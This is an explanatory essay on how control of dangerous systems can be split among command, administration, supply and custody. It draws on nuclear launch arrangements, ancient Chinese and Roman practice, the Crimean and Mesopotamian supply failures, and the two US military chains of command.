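# Separating command from administration and supply in the control of weapons, critical systems and AI

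## Command, administration and supply as separate powers

Control of a dangerous system includes the powers of command, administration and supply, which different people can hold. For a weapon, command means deciding when it fires, administration means maintaining it and training the people who handle it, and supply means providing the fuel. In many armies, the people who hold these powers all answer to the same general. Elsewhere, rulers and legislatures have given the powers to separate bodies, sometimes to prevent anyone from using the system alone and sometimes only because it was cheaper. Armies, nuclear arsenals, United Nations missions and internet security all provide examples. The same choice now arises with artificial intelligence (AI), since the company that directs a model may rent the computers it runs on.

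Dividing control makes misuse harder, because anyone who wants to misuse the system needs help from people who have no reason to give it. It also lets more people obstruct proper use, through ill will or by being out of reach. Whether the protection against misuse outweighs the risk of obstruction depends on which powers a state or company divides, so the powers need exact names.

### Four offices and one missile regiment

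Imagine a regiment armed with liquid-fuelled nuclear missiles. A general staff in the capital sends its launch orders. A personnel directorate recruits, trains and pays the crews, and keeps the maintenance logs and the list of people who may enter the site. Another agency, with its own guards, holds the warheads in a depot some miles away. A fuel service brings propellant for the missiles, diesel for the generators and food for everyone.

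The general staff has *operational direction*, the power to decide what a system or force does and when, which armies usually call command of operations. The directorate has *administration*, which is power over upkeep, staffing, training, access and records, without the power to order use. The fuel service handles *logistics*, the provision of what the system runs on. The warhead agency has *custody*, which means physical or technical possession of a system or of its essential part. If a warhead has a coded lock and only the agency knows the code, the agency keeps technical possession even after the warhead has moved to the regiment's bunker. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a chapter on nuclear and cyber command, describe such locks as systems that "separate possession from usability".

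Authority is *divided* when two or more of these powers belong to bodies that do not answer to each other. It may be divided only below a certain level. For example, if one defence minister can dismiss the heads of all four offices, they can check one another but not the minister.

It helps to ask separately whether each office can start a launch, stop one, and keep the regiment running from month to month.

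| Office | Power | Start a launch? | Stop a launch? | Keep the regiment going? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General staff | Operational direction | Yes, by an order, if the other offices have done their work | Yes, by withholding or cancelling the order | No |
| Personnel directorate | Administration | No | Yes, but slowly, by withdrawing crews or access | Yes, for people and upkeep |
| Warhead agency | Custody | No | Yes, until it hands over the warheads (or the code) | Only the warheads |
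| Fuel service | Logistics | No | Yes, until the tanks are full | Yes, for fuel, power and food |

Only one of the four offices can start a launch, but any of them can stop one. A *veto* is the power to prevent an action without the power to start it, and most of what people call "control" over a system by its suppliers and keepers is a veto. A fuel officer who disapproves of a war can keep the missiles on the ground but cannot pick a different target. He can offer fuel on condition that the general staff aims elsewhere. If the staff refuses, no missiles are launched.

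A supplier that can also operate the system can use it without orders. A fuel service, for example, could launch missiles on its own if it had trained crews, access to the warheads and the launch codes. Determining who is in command therefore requires knowing who has the skill and access to use the system once it is ready, as well as who supplies what.

Vetoes also expire. The fuel service loses its veto over a launch when the tanks are full, and the warhead agency loses its veto when the crew bolts on an unlocked warhead. From then on, the crew is physically able to launch. The table leaves the crew out because they are supposed to do only what the general staff tells them. How fast a supply veto works depends on what the regiment has in store. If it has a month of food, stopping deliveries takes a month to have an effect, whereas cutting the electricity to a site without generators works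 at once.

### Two-person rules, dual keys and separate functions

Suppose two officers in the launch bunker must each turn a key to launch. This is a *two-person rule*, under which no one may perform a critical task alone. Both officers serve under the same colonel, and the general staff can order both of them to turn their keys. The rule protects against one officer who is drunk, bribed or mistaken. It adds little protection against a bad order from above, beyond a second person who might refuse it.

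Now suppose that the missiles stand on an ally's soil and the allied government has put its own officer in one of the two chairs. The bunker looks exactly as it did before. But it now has a *dual key*, an arrangement in which two authorities must each consent, by a physical key or a formal approval, before anyone uses the system. Neither government can order the other's officer to turn. A visitor could not tell the two bunkers apart by inspecting the equipment, because the difference lies in who can give orders to the person holding the key. (Cryptographers have generalised shared consent into the threshold scheme, in which any *k* of *n* holders can use a secret and fewer cannot.)

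The fuel service and the warhead agency take part in neither arrangement. They deliver propellant and release warheads, and nobody asks them to approve a launch. This is a *separation of functions*, in which different authorities perform different acts. It can stop a launch that the fuel service and the warhead agency never knew about. Their distance from the launch decision can also make the safeguard fail, because a clerk whose job is to deliver fuel will normally deliver it, whatever it is for.

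These distinctions matter when people propose reforms. In 2017 the political scientist Peter Feaver gave a statement to a United States Senate committee on the president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. The statement, *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (Feaver 2017), mentioned proposals to require additional cabinet officials to certify a launch order in some circumstances, and to require the president to consult Congress in certain scenarios before an order would count as legal. Because the president can dismiss cabinet members, requiring their certification is closer to a two-person rule at a very high level than to a dual key, unless the law also protects an official who refuses. Congress is a real second authority because it does not answer to the president, but a duty to consult it gives it no veto. Feaver took no side on these proposals and warned that they raise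 hard constitutional questions about the president's powers.

### Always and never

A control system for a dangerous weapon must ensure that the weapon always works when the proper authority orders it and never works otherwise. Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma. He argues that nuclear deterrence depends on adversaries believing they could not disable the arsenal with a clever first strike. An adversary that thought it could would have a powerful reason to attack early in a crisis. But a single accidental or unauthorised detonation might start an escalation that nobody could stop. American designers have therefore fitted warheads with sensors that block detonation unless the weapon goes through the expected sequence of physical effects, such as spin and change of altitude. Launch crews authenticate every order, and some weapons carry coded locks.

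*Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Slocombe, 2006), a paper by a former senior Pentagon official, lists ways a proper order can fail. Enemy action may keep it from arriving, or the codes that release the weapons may not get through. The recipients may doubt that the order is genuine, or they may refuse to obey. Several of these failures result from the "never" measures. A missing code can block a proper order only if the weapons require one, and stricter authentication gives a crew more reasons to doubt an order.

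Requiring more offices to cooperate in a launch makes misuse less likely, but it also makes a proper order more likely to fail. Suppose a launch needs *n* offices. Each office responds to a proper order with probability *p*, and a conspirator can corrupt each one with probability *q*, all independently. A proper order then succeeds with probability *pⁿ*, and a conspiracy with probability *qⁿ*. With the invented figures *p* = 0.99 and *q* = 0.01, going from one office to four cuts the chance of misuse from one in a hundred to one in a hundred million, while reliability falls only from 99 to about 96 per cent.

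This trade-off is less favourable than it looks, because *p* = 0.99 describes a quiet day. After a surprise attack, each office might have only an 80 per cent chance of responding. All four would then respond about 41 per cent of the time, in the situation for which the state bought the weapons. The figure for misuse is also too optimistic, because the offices may share telephone lines and one forged message may fool them all. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one event or influence defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Adding offices helps much less when the same trick works on each of them.

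Measures to ensure that weapons can "always" be used when authorised can weaken the assurance that they will "never" be used otherwise. The clearest example is pre-delegation, in which a president authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, in case an attack kills the president or cuts communications. Feaver and Geers report that between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations up to seven senior American commanders held such authority. In their view, pre-delegation costs almost nothing compared with communications built to survive any attack, keeps legal authority with the elected leader, and lets a president draw the conditions as tightly as he likes. But it works only if the commander already has everything a launch requires, since nobody will be available to send a missing code. The commander can therefore make an unauthorised order look authorised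 to everyone below him, so preventing unauthorised use depends on the integrity of a handful of officers. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, whose bombers carried much of the American arsenal, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack he would destroy them before they took off. The public record does not establish that anyone had given him that authority, though he later believed he had it in practice.

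Feaver and Geers identify a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons more strictly than ordinary arms, and so call the problem a trilemma. They say pre-delegation favours "always" at the expense of the other two demands.

A "never" measure can defeat its own purpose, so copying strict controls uncritically is risky. Feaver describes a "paradox of control". The more tightly superiors restrict a unit, to the point where it can hardly do its job, the stronger its incentive to find work-arounds, which the superiors may not know about or understand. He reports that past reviews of American nuclear command found problems with rules and people more often than with equipment. A division of authority that looks strict on an organisation chart may therefore contain a work-around that someone introduced years ago to get the work done.

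### Unity of command, and two early divisions

The old military principle of *unity of command* conflicts with this separation. It gives each force one commander, who answers to one superior and controls what the task requires. A single commander can act quickly, avoids contradictory orders and is clearly responsible when something goes wrong. President Eisenhower, who had led an allied coalition, appealed to this reasoning in 1958 at a meeting on pre-delegating nuclear air-defence weapons. According to notes quoted by Feaver and Geers, he stressed the weakness of coalitions and said it largely explained Napoleon's success. Feaver and Geers find a similar danger in plans to pass presidential command automatically down a line of officials during a war. If communications with one of them came back and then failed again, the country could have "multiple presidents".

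Unity of command can serve political control as well as help win battles. Slocombe points out that each missile unit and submarine has a particular officer in command, within an established chain of discipline, and he treats this as central to civilian control. A government needs to know who must obey its orders. Of the arrangements above, a two-person rule does not affect unity of command, but a dual key breaks it for one act. A separation of functions leaves one person giving operational orders, but that person may have to answer for a failure caused by someone else's supply office.

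States were dividing these powers long before nuclear weapons. In ancient China, a ruler could leave troops with a general and still keep the power to move them by using a bronze tally in two interlocking halves. With the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Tally in the shape of a tiger (Hu fu)*, from the Han dynasty (206 BCE–220 CE), the emperor kept one half and the commanding officer kept the other, and the officer accepted only orders that came with the matching half. The Hunan Museum describes an exception for emergencies, when the general could light the beacon fire without asking the king's permission. This was an early form of pre-delegation. Rome separated command from supply. Its praetorian prefects, the emperor's deputies, commanded troops and by about 300 CE also raised the army's supplies. McCunn (2017), in *Supply and Command*, a study of how the late Roman army fed itself, finds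 no prefect with a military career after 312, when the emperor Constantine defeated a rival's prefect in Italy. Constantine gave the prefects' military powers to new generals, the *magistri militum* ("masters of the soldiers"), around 328 by the dating in *À propos de la création des magistri militum* (2020), but left the prefects in charge of supply.

Historians disagree about why Constantine made the change. Zosimus, a pagan who disliked Constantine and wrote nearly two centuries later, presents it in *New History* 2.33 as a device to weaken the prefects. *À propos de la création des magistri militum* argues that Constantine meant to relieve them of work during hard campaigns on the Danube. Whatever the motive, relations between emperors and prefects seem to have improved. Porena (2025), in *Présences menaçantes et loyauté absolue*, traces a shift from mutual distrust to absolute loyalty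 as the office lost its military power.

Zosimus thought that dividing these powers weakened discipline. He wrote that soldiers had behaved because the man who paid them could also punish them, and that once these were two different men, the soldiers did as they pleased. His complaint qualifies the rule that supply gives only a veto, since a paymaster who can also punish is close to being a commander. But Zosimus was a hostile writer judging events he never saw, and it would be rash to blame later Roman defeats on the division. The evidence on supply is better. McCunn concludes that the divided system generally supplied the late Roman army, though with a great deal of waste.

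## Army supply outside the general's command: the Crimea and British India

Rome's divided system at least kept its army supplied. Britain also kept supply outside its generals' control in the nineteenth century, but in the winter of 1854–55 thousands of its soldiers died in the Crimea, most of them from disease, a few miles from the harbour where their supplies came ashore. Fifty years later the British government of India gave one general both command and supply, and its army's supply system also broke down, in Mesopotamia (now Iraq) in 1915–16. Taken alone, the Crimea seems to support uniting the two powers and Mesopotamia seems to support dividing them, and people at the time drew both lessons.

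### The Treasury's Commissariat

In September 1854 British and French troops landed in the Crimea, a peninsula on the Black Sea, to capture the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Lord Raglan commanded the British force, but the Commissariat, a civilian department of the Treasury (Britain's finance ministry), bought and carried the force's food and forage. The Commissariat's chief in the field, Commissary-General William Filder, provided what Raglan asked for, but when he needed supplies from Britain, he wrote to Sir Charles Trevelyan, who supervised the department from the Treasury in London.

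This arrangement was meant to control spending. An army abroad bought much of what it needed locally, at prices nobody in London could check. In a March 1855 debate recorded in Hansard, the parliamentary record, the Commons heard that commissaries had to be very trustworthy because their work required wide discretion over public funds. Under the Treasury, they answered to the ministry that had to find the money rather than to a general, who had every reason to want more supplies.

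The Treasury restrained spending, sometimes at a bad moment. One witness, whose evidence is summarised on Dickens Journals Online, an archive of Charles Dickens's magazines, described a proposal to buy mules that officials thought good but too expensive. Three months later Trevelyan sent him to Spain to buy 500. He paid between £15 and £30 a head, so the animals cost at most £15,000. A commissariat officer went with him to watch the expenses, and remarked when the exchange rate was high that the government would not like it. In 1855 Parliament had to consider spending £238,250 on transport in the war zone, because the service had broken down.

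### From Balaklava to the camps

The British landed their supplies at the small harbour of Balaklava and camped outside Sevastopol. No proper road joined the two, so pack animals and carts had to take everything up a track. The barren country could not provide enough hay for the animals, so the army depended on shipments from Britain. When the hay ran short, the animals weakened and died, and the survivors carried less to the men.

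On 7 November 1854, according to The Victorian Web, Raglan sent Filder a minute telling him the army would spend the winter in the Crimea and asking him to provision it accordingly. Filder wrote home for 1,250,000 pounds of biscuit a month, along with salt meat, rum and forage. On 13 November he wrote again, reporting that he had plenty of food and transport but feared the road would break up. The next day a hurricane destroyed much of what he had accumulated.

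When such an order reached London, the Treasury asked the Admiralty to forward the goods, according to Trevelyan's evidence, also on Dickens Journals Online. Trevelyan could not say for certain whether the Admiralty had done so. His department had assumed that it had, reasoning that somebody would have told the Treasury if the ships had not arrived. Colonel North told the Commons in 1857 that the army had urgently demanded 2,200 tons of hay and received only 228, about a tenth, by 28 January. He based these figures, recorded in Hansard, on what he believed Filder had stated.

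The Treasury had nothing to do with the road. Sir John Burgoyne, a senior engineer, testified that making roads was strictly the duty of the Quartermaster-General, an officer on Raglan's own staff. Nobody consulted Burgoyne about building one, and he never complained to Raglan that there was none. He thought that 1,500 labourers sent out early in November to make the road would have done more good than the later railway. According to the summary on Dickens Journals Online, Burgoyne also said that neither he nor Filder knew on 8 November that the army would winter there. This is hard to reconcile with Raglan's minute of the day before.

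Raglan had chosen Balaklava, and the army, not the Commissariat, left many of the transport animals behind at Varna, in Bulgaria, when it sailed for the Crimea. The French managed better, and on Boxing Day they had enough horses to lend the British 500.

Each load of hay therefore depended on the Treasury to order it, the Admiralty to ship it, the Commissariat to land and carry it, and the Quartermaster-General to provide a road. Each could do its own part, or believe that it had, while the horses starved. Deputy Commissary-General William Drake, one of Filder's senior officers, told investigators in March 1855 that he had always been able to meet the divisions' requisitions for rations, apart from occasional delays caused by weather and a shortage of boats. His testimony, transcribed in Down Rabbit Holes' *The Drake Letters 071*, may well be true, because a ration issued at the harbour counted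 as supplied whether or not an animal was fit to take it to the camp.

### The dead, and the officers' defence

Newspaper reports of the winter led the Commons to vote in January 1855 for an inquiry under the radical member John Roebuck. The vote brought down the government. Critics had objected that a committee in London could not fairly judge officers abroad, so the new government also sent two commissioners, Sir John McNeill and Colonel Alexander Tulloch, to the Crimea. They questioned the commanding officer, surgeon and quartermaster of every corps.

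The commissioners McNeill and Tulloch put the army's average mortality in the Crimea at 35 per cent. Sir De Lacy Evans, a general and member of Parliament who asked for the medical returns behind that figure, pointed out in Hansard that some regiments had evidently lost far more. One commissariat officer told the commissioners that nearly 40 per cent of the transport animals had died. In *The Drake Letters*, Stevens cites a wider count from the war secretary, Lord Panmure, of more than 19,000 dead, over 15,000 of them from disease, in an army with a standing strength of about 30,000.

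The commissioners criticised Filder for a lack of resourcefulness. They thought he had not adapted his methods to the difficulties, and that his department knew too little of the region, its people and its language. They recommended that a senior military officer take charge of supply in the field. A minister, Frederick Peel, observed that such an officer would take over the most important part of the Commissariat's duties, which the commissioners presumably intended.

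Their report also criticised army officers, and in 1856 a Board of General Officers met at Chelsea to hear the officers' answers. The Board accepted the defence that the troops had suffered mainly from a lack of land transport, which had failed mainly for lack of forage. It agreed that forage was short because the Treasury had neglected to send hay from Britain, and that the officers on the spot had not been careless.

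Trevelyan denied the charge. The Board had blamed his office without hearing from him, which Colonel North thought unfair to everyone concerned. Sir William Codrington replied that the Board existed to hear from officers who had been criticised, and that Trevelyan had no reason to appear because nobody had criticised him to the Board. Tulloch attacked the Board's work in print. According to The Spectator, which took his side, he showed that the Board had often accepted the officers' word without supporting evidence, sometimes when documents in front of it contradicted them.

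The hay figures partly support the officers, since an army that receives a tenth of its hay cannot keep its animals alive, but they do not prove that the Treasury was at fault. Drake, who defended the Commissariat in public, wrote privately that Filder had delayed mails, and requisitions with them. A slow Admiralty would have produced the same shortage. Some of the damage came from decisions inside Raglan's command, above all those about the road and the animals left at Varna. *Reporting the Crimean War* finds nothing surprising in what went wrong after an inexperienced army landed late in the season in a country it hardly knew. Divided authority was one cause among several, and it made blame harder to assign because every office could point to another that it did not control.

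The timing suggests that the division between command and supply was not the only cause of the shortages. Stevens shows that the government was already planning in August 1854, before the army reached the Crimea, to move the Commissariat from the Treasury to the War Department. It made the move in December, but at the end of January the army still lacked nine-tenths of its hay. The old system may still have been at fault, since moving the Commissariat to another department could not have produced a road or a shipload of hay within weeks. Stevens raises the possibility, without claiming to settle it, that the transfer made matters worse by distracting both departments. The government also created a separate transport corps under Colonel McMurdo, which had money to buy animals around the Mediterranean and no duties other than transport.

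### Two soldiers on the Viceroy's Council

British India kept its own division between army command and administration for another half-century. The Viceroy, Britain's governor-general, ruled through a small Council that worked as a cabinet and included two soldiers. The Commander-in-Chief recruited, organised and trained the army and led it in war. The Military Member ran the Military Department, which prepared the army's budget, controlled the departments that spent it, and kept the records. He usually ranked below the Commander-in-Chief, but the Commander-in-Chief's requests reached the Council through him.

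The Commander-in-Chief kept training and personnel, so this arrangement did not quite separate command from administration. The Military Member controlled supply and the rest of the administration, and gave a second opinion on military policy. Both men answered to the Viceroy in Council, so the division of authority over the army began only below that level, much as it begins below the president in the modern American forces.

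*Curzon, Kitchener and the Problem of Indian Army Administration, 1899-1909* (Lydgate, 1965) gives two reasons for the arrangement. The Military Department was there to provide an expert check on army spending, which took about £20 million of India's £82 million revenue in 1905. The government also wanted more than one military opinion. Lord Roberts, who had commanded in India for seven years, told the House of Lords in 1905 that no Viceroy should depend on the advice of a single soldier, however eminent. He thought such dependence a positive danger if the Commander-in-Chief was a stranger to India and might not understand the Indian troops on whom British rule rested.

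Lord Kitchener, who became Commander-in-Chief in 1902, wanted to abolish the post of Military Member. He called the system "dual control" and complained that two headquarters did one job, and did it slowly. The Military Department could criticise his proposals, send them back and then oppose them in Council through the Military Member, so an officer of lower rank was judging the proposals of the head of the army. Kitchener believed that this system would collapse in a great war, which at the time meant a war with Russia. He also thought that responsibility should rest with one man. The Crimean winter would have been a good example for his case.

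Lord Curzon, Viceroy from 1899, defended the division, and all his colleagues in the government of India except Kitchener agreed with him. His fullest surviving attack on uniting the two offices is a speech to the Lords in 1909, printed in Hansard. He pointed out that a Commander-in-Chief who held both would draw up a proposal, submit it to himself as head of the Army Department, approve it, recommend it to the Council as the only soldier there, vote for it and then carry it out. The Council would hear only one side of every military question, and could either accept his advice or take the much greater risk of overruling the head of the army.

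Curzon also argued that the job was too much for one man, who would have to inspect troops, prepare for war, run a war office, defend a budget and, as a member of the Council, read papers on irrigation and the police. He thought only a Napoleon could do all this, and that the system would break down at once if the post ever went to someone idle or ill. An official paper in the Qatar Digital Library raised the related question of who would run the office if the Commander-in-Chief had to leave for the field.

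The government in London ended the old system in 1905 with a compromise. It abolished the post of Military Member, moved most of his work to the Commander-in-Chief, and left military stores to a new Military Supply Member, who was also supposed to give the Viceroy an independent opinion. Curzon thought no one could do both, because an officer who bought stores in a department plainly subordinate to Kitchener's would carry no weight as a critic of Kitchener. He asked London to appoint a strong candidate and resigned when it refused. The post went to an ordnance officer. By June 1907 the Secretary of State for India, Lord Morley, doubted that the new department had enough work to justify keeping it, and the government abolished it in 1909, leaving the Commander-in-Chief in charge of both command and supply.

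Curzon was hardly neutral, having lost his job over the question, but he made his prediction five years before the war that tested it.

### The breakdown in Mesopotamia

In the autumn of 1914 London ordered the Indian government to send a brigade to the head of the Persian Gulf, partly to protect an oil installation. The force took the port of Basra and grew to two divisions. In 1915, under General Sir John Nixon, it moved up the Tigris in stages and reached Kut in September. It then advanced towards Baghdad, failed at Ctesiphon in November, fell back to Kut and came under siege there. The attempts to relieve it resulted in some 23,000 casualties, and more than a division surrendered.

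Parliament set up an inquiry, and the Mesopotamia Commission's *Report of the Commission Appointed by Act of Parliament* (1917) describes a supply failure similar to the Crimean one. Beyond Basra the army depended on river steamers of a special type. It had been short of them since it left tidal water, and every advance lengthened the journey. In early 1916 the relief force fought without large numbers of men and guns that were stuck at Basra for lack of transport. The port also had badly inadequate facilities for unloading cargo and repairing river craft.

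Medical care broke down along with the transport. The expedition lacked medical staff and land ambulances, and it ordered hospital steamers far too late. The Commission found that this caused avoidable suffering, which was worst after Ctesiphon and after the battles of January 1916. Indian soldiers on a deficient ration also had a serious outbreak of scurvy.

General Sir Beauchamp Duff, the Commander-in-Chief, ran all this from Simla, a hill town in the Himalayas. Nearly everything for Mesopotamia left from Bombay, and the wounded came back there, yet Duff neither visited the port during the crisis nor stationed a permanent member of his headquarters staff there. Requests for stores that an officer in Bombay could have settled went to Simla and back. Civilians in Bombay knew more about the campaign than the headquarters did. One witness who travelled to Simla or Delhi straight from Basra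 found that officials did not believe him and produced despatches that contradicted what he had seen. In February 1916 the Viceroy, Lord Hardinge, wrote that he had "at last succeeded in convincing the military authorities" how bad the medical arrangements were.

The Mesopotamia Commission thought that combining the two offices had contributed to this. Sir Edmund Barrow, military secretary at the India Office in London, told it that the Commander-in-Chief was trying to do the work of six men and that his old duties had lapsed. Duff disagreed about peacetime, but conceded that in war the two jobs were too much for one person and that he had had no time for the special work of a Commander-in-Chief. The commissioners observed that under the old system the Military Member had stayed at the seat of government while the Commander-in-Chief went out to inspect his troops.

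The union had not even produced the speed Kitchener wanted. The Commander-in-Chief's headquarters and the Army Department remained separate offices under the same man, and they exchanged papers as before. J. B. Brunyate, an official who had been financial adviser to both, told the Mesopotamia Commission how a request for more mules was handled. The Quartermaster-General first sounded out the Commander-in-Chief, then sent a written proposal through the clerks and secretaries of the Army Department and the financial adviser's office. If the adviser objected, the proposal went back to the Army Department, then to the Army Member (the Commander-in-Chief again), the Finance Member, and perhaps the Viceroy and the full Council. A disputed case took many weeks, and machine guns would take longer than mules because more branches had to comment. The Commission called the system astounding, but acknowledged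 that officials had largely set the procedure aside once the war began.

### Three explanations for one failure

The report of 1917 offers at least two other explanations, and both have a good deal of evidence behind them.

One is that London and Simla had both held down military spending in the years before the war. A proposal in force in 1914 set the normal level at £19.5 million and allowed improvements only out of savings. The Indian army had equipped itself to fight lightly armed tribes on the North-West Frontier. Only four of the twelve general hospitals it was supposed to be able to mobilise were complete. Even after the war started, the Indian government spent slightly less on its army in 1914–15 than it had budgeted for in peacetime, and London was paying the extra cost of the expedition.

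The habit of economy mattered as much as the sums. The Commission found no proof that the Finance Department had definitely refused any urgent demand from the soldiers, but officers had learned not to make demands. An earlier inquiry into the medical breakdown quoted a senior officer who said his colleagues understood that they should keep quiet, keep spending down, and expect any request to be cut by half. In January 1916 General Cowper, who was responsible for transport in Mesopotamia, helped draft a telegram warning that without more shipping the army would have to give up the relief of Kut. Duff threatened to dismiss him over any more "querulous or petulant demands for shipping". Duff later said that he had seen a distorted paraphrase of the telegram and had withdrawn the rebuke. When the Commission asked for the paraphrase, he said it had been destroyed.

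Curzon had predicted that a Council with only one military adviser would find it hard to refuse that adviser, but pressure to save money meant that Sir O'Moore Creagh, who held both offices until 1914, had the opposite experience. He controlled supply but not the budget. He told the Commission that he had constantly pointed out shortages of machine guns, howitzers, transport and medical equipment, and that the Viceroy and the Finance Department overruled him so often that he decided to leave some six months early.

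Economy explains why the force was badly equipped at the start, but the division of responsibility between London and India better explains why it marched on Baghdad in that condition. The India Office in London made policy for the campaign, and the Indian government managed it. The Commission called this unworkable because the minister who set the aims did not know what the force could do, and the government that ran the force did not prepare for new aims even when it had proposed them. A major decision could involve Nixon, Duff, the Viceroy, the Secretary of State, the war committee and finally the Cabinet. The Secretary of State and the Viceroy conducted much of this business in private telegrams that their own Councils never saw. One contained a warning that 60,000 Turkish troops might be gathering near Baghdad. Because it was marked private, nobody filed it in the Military Department,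 and it never reached Nixon.

Conditions improved markedly only after the War Office in London took sole charge in 1916, and the Commission presented this as striking proof of the value of unity of control. The timing is weak evidence for that, because the War Office brought money, steamers and port equipment as well as a shorter chain of command, and some improvement would have come anyway as the scale of the disaster became known. The Indian offices remained united in 1917 while the army in Mesopotamia was recovering, so their union cannot have been enough by itself to cause the failure. The union did its damage while the man who held the offices was also running a distant campaign.

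A Military Member might have freed Duff to visit Bombay and Basra, and would have given the Viceroy another soldier to consult. But he too would have sat in Simla reading the same cheerful despatches, and checking expenditure had been one of the post's main duties. Hardinge did not consult his Council about the advance on Baghdad, so a second soldier on it might have heard no more than the civilian members did. The Commission wanted the two departments merged and the Commander-in-Chief given time to inspect his forces, and did not ask for the old post back. Of the three explanations, the split between London and India best accounts for the decision to advance, economy for the poor equipment, and the union of offices for how long headquarters refused to believe what was happening.

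The Commission praised unity of control but also thought that two men had once done the Indian job better than one. These findings are consistent because a single authority can be responsible for both a campaign and its supplies and still give the daily work to different people.

### What the two failures shared

In both campaigns the people responsible for supply learned the plan late. Filder received Raglan's minute a week before the hurricane. In Mesopotamia the government approved the advance on Baghdad on condition that two promised divisions would be available, but the inspector-general of communications heard about transport for them only after the approval. Cowper did not learn until November 1915 that the divisions were coming, and for a time he could not tell his own officers, because the staff feared that the Turks would hear of the reinforcements and retreat without a fight. This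 secrecy arose within a single command, even though supply was under the general.

Both armies had also been organised for a different task. Raglan wrote in January 1855, as quoted by Friends of Millbank, that the British army's organisation suited garrison duty at home and in the colonies and was "undoubtedly defective for operations in the field". The Indian army had prepared for its own frontier. In each case, work on the cheap but slow preparations, such as a road or a stock of river steamers, would have had to begin months before anyone could prove that the army needed them, and finance officials were reluctant to pay for things that might not be needed. The Indian government turned down a military railway in Mesopotamia partly because it feared having to pay for it after the war.

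Superiors dismissed the warnings that did reach them. When Raglan forwarded a warning about the severity of Crimean winters, the war minister, the Duke of Newcastle, replied that Raglan was misinformed and sent him a book describing the climate as one of the mildest in the world. Commander Hamilton, the chief marine transport officer in Mesopotamia, proposed ordering river steamers at the start of the campaign. The staff did not take up the idea, and since nobody told him where the army was going next, he did not press it again.

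Divided control is attractive as a safeguard because it gives the supplier a veto. Officials at the Treasury and in Simla, however, wanted their armies to succeed, and their failures held those armies back without anyone having to decide to do so or answer for it. To prevent a reckless advance deliberately, either office would have needed early knowledge of the plan and enough standing to make the general wait, and Filder and Hamilton had neither.

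## The two chains of command in the United States armed forces

Unlike Filder in the Crimea and Hamilton in Mesopotamia, the people who prepare American forces for war have high standing. The Departments of the Army, the Navy and the Air Force each have a civilian secretary and at least one uniformed chief, and Congress votes money to each department separately. In *Supporting the Warfighter of Today and Tomorrow*, Donley (2015), a former Air Force secretary, told the Senate that the departments handle roughly 80 per cent of the defence budget. They do not, however, decide where their forces fight.

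The power to command forces belongs to a separate chain. Under the U.S. Code's *Combatant Commands*, orders run from the president to the Secretary of Defense and then to a *combatant commander*, an officer who directs all the forces assigned to a region, such as Europe, or to a function, such as transport. Donley counted nine of these commands in 2015. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, may pass on the orders and speak for the commanders in Washington, but under the U.S. Code's *Role of Chairman of Joint Chiefs of Staff*, these duties give him no authority to command them.

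The other chain runs from the Secretary of Defense to the secretaries of the three departments and down through the service chiefs. In *The Operational and Administrative Militaries* (2019), the legal scholar Mark Nevitt argues that the country in effect has two militaries. The "administrative" military recruits, trains and equips people and looks after their health. It then provides them to the "operational" military, which plans and fights wars.

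### Taking the services out of operations

For most of American history the Army and the Navy fought under separate commands, with only the president above both, and they cooperated badly. *Evolution of Department of Defense Directive 5100.01* (Eilon, Lyon and colleagues, 2020), a Pentagon history, describes the siege of Santiago in 1898, when the Navy virtually abandoned the Army, which then seized Spanish ships over the Navy's protests. Even in the Second World War the Pacific never had a single American commander. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Eisenhower and the Eight Warlords* (2017), the only workable solution was to divide the ocean down the middle between General Douglas MacArthur and Admiral Chester Nimitz.

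Congress created the post of Secretary of Defense in 1947 and strengthened it in 1949, but the services kept directing operations. Each region's forces had a joint commander, and one of the military departments acted as his "executive agent". A presidential order therefore went to the Secretary of Defense, then to the secretary of that department, then to its military chief, and then to the commander in the field. President Eisenhower had added the civilian secretaries to this chain in 1953. Eisenhower (1958), in *Special Message to the Congress on Reorganization of the Defense Establishment*, called the chain cumbersome in peacetime and "not usable in time of war".

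The joint commander at the end of the chain also had less power than his title implied. Each service's contingent had its own commander, and he could use some of his powers over them only in an emergency. During the Korean War, the Navy was reluctant to put its aircraft carriers under the officer who controlled the air campaign. Eilon and colleagues add that the Army and the Air Force were still using incompatible radios well into the war.

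Missiles made the delay more dangerous. The Soviet Union launched the first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and the Sputnik satellite two months later. Eisenhower told Congress that warning times were vanishing. He asked it to remove the departments from the chain of command and give the joint commanders full authority over their forces, which only the Secretary of Defense or the president could take away. The departments would keep administration, training and logistics. Eisenhower thought they would do this work better once they no longer had to run operations.

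Eisenhower's opponents saw the services' share of command as a safeguard. Carl Vinson, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, warned that strengthening the Secretary was an invitation to a "man on horseback", meaning a military strongman. Eisenhower thought the services' share weakened civilian control, because every extra headquarters between the president and the forces made it less clear who was responsible, and civilians could not reliably control officers whose responsibilities were unclear. The Navy and the Marine Corps had a more practical worry, that a powerful Secretary might take away naval aircraft or abolish the Marines. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, their resistance disappeared once the bill protected both by name in its first full paragraph.

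Congress gave Eisenhower most of what he wanted in the Defense Reorganization Act of 1958, and the military departments lost control of operations. But Congress refused to give the defence budget to the Secretary of Defense as a lump sum, so the departments kept their own appropriations.

The services also kept some influence over operations. Their chiefs still sat as the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which advised the president on operations and passed on his orders. According to an article on History News Network, these two roles undermined the clear chain of command Eisenhower had wanted. When the Air Force proposed a single command for long-range bombers and missile submarines, the Navy would not agree, and no such command existed until 1992.

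Three operations then revived the case for reform. In April 1980 a mission to rescue American hostages in Iran ended at a desert staging area with eight servicemen dead, and the official investigation criticised the lack of unified command and the services' inability to work together. In October 1983 a bomb destroyed the Marine barracks in Beirut, and a commission blamed restrictive rules of engagement and a "tortured chain of command". Two days after the bombing, American forces invaded Grenada and defeated a much weaker enemy, although the services barely communicated with one another. General David Jones, while still chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had already told Congress that he had tried and failed to reform the system from inside.

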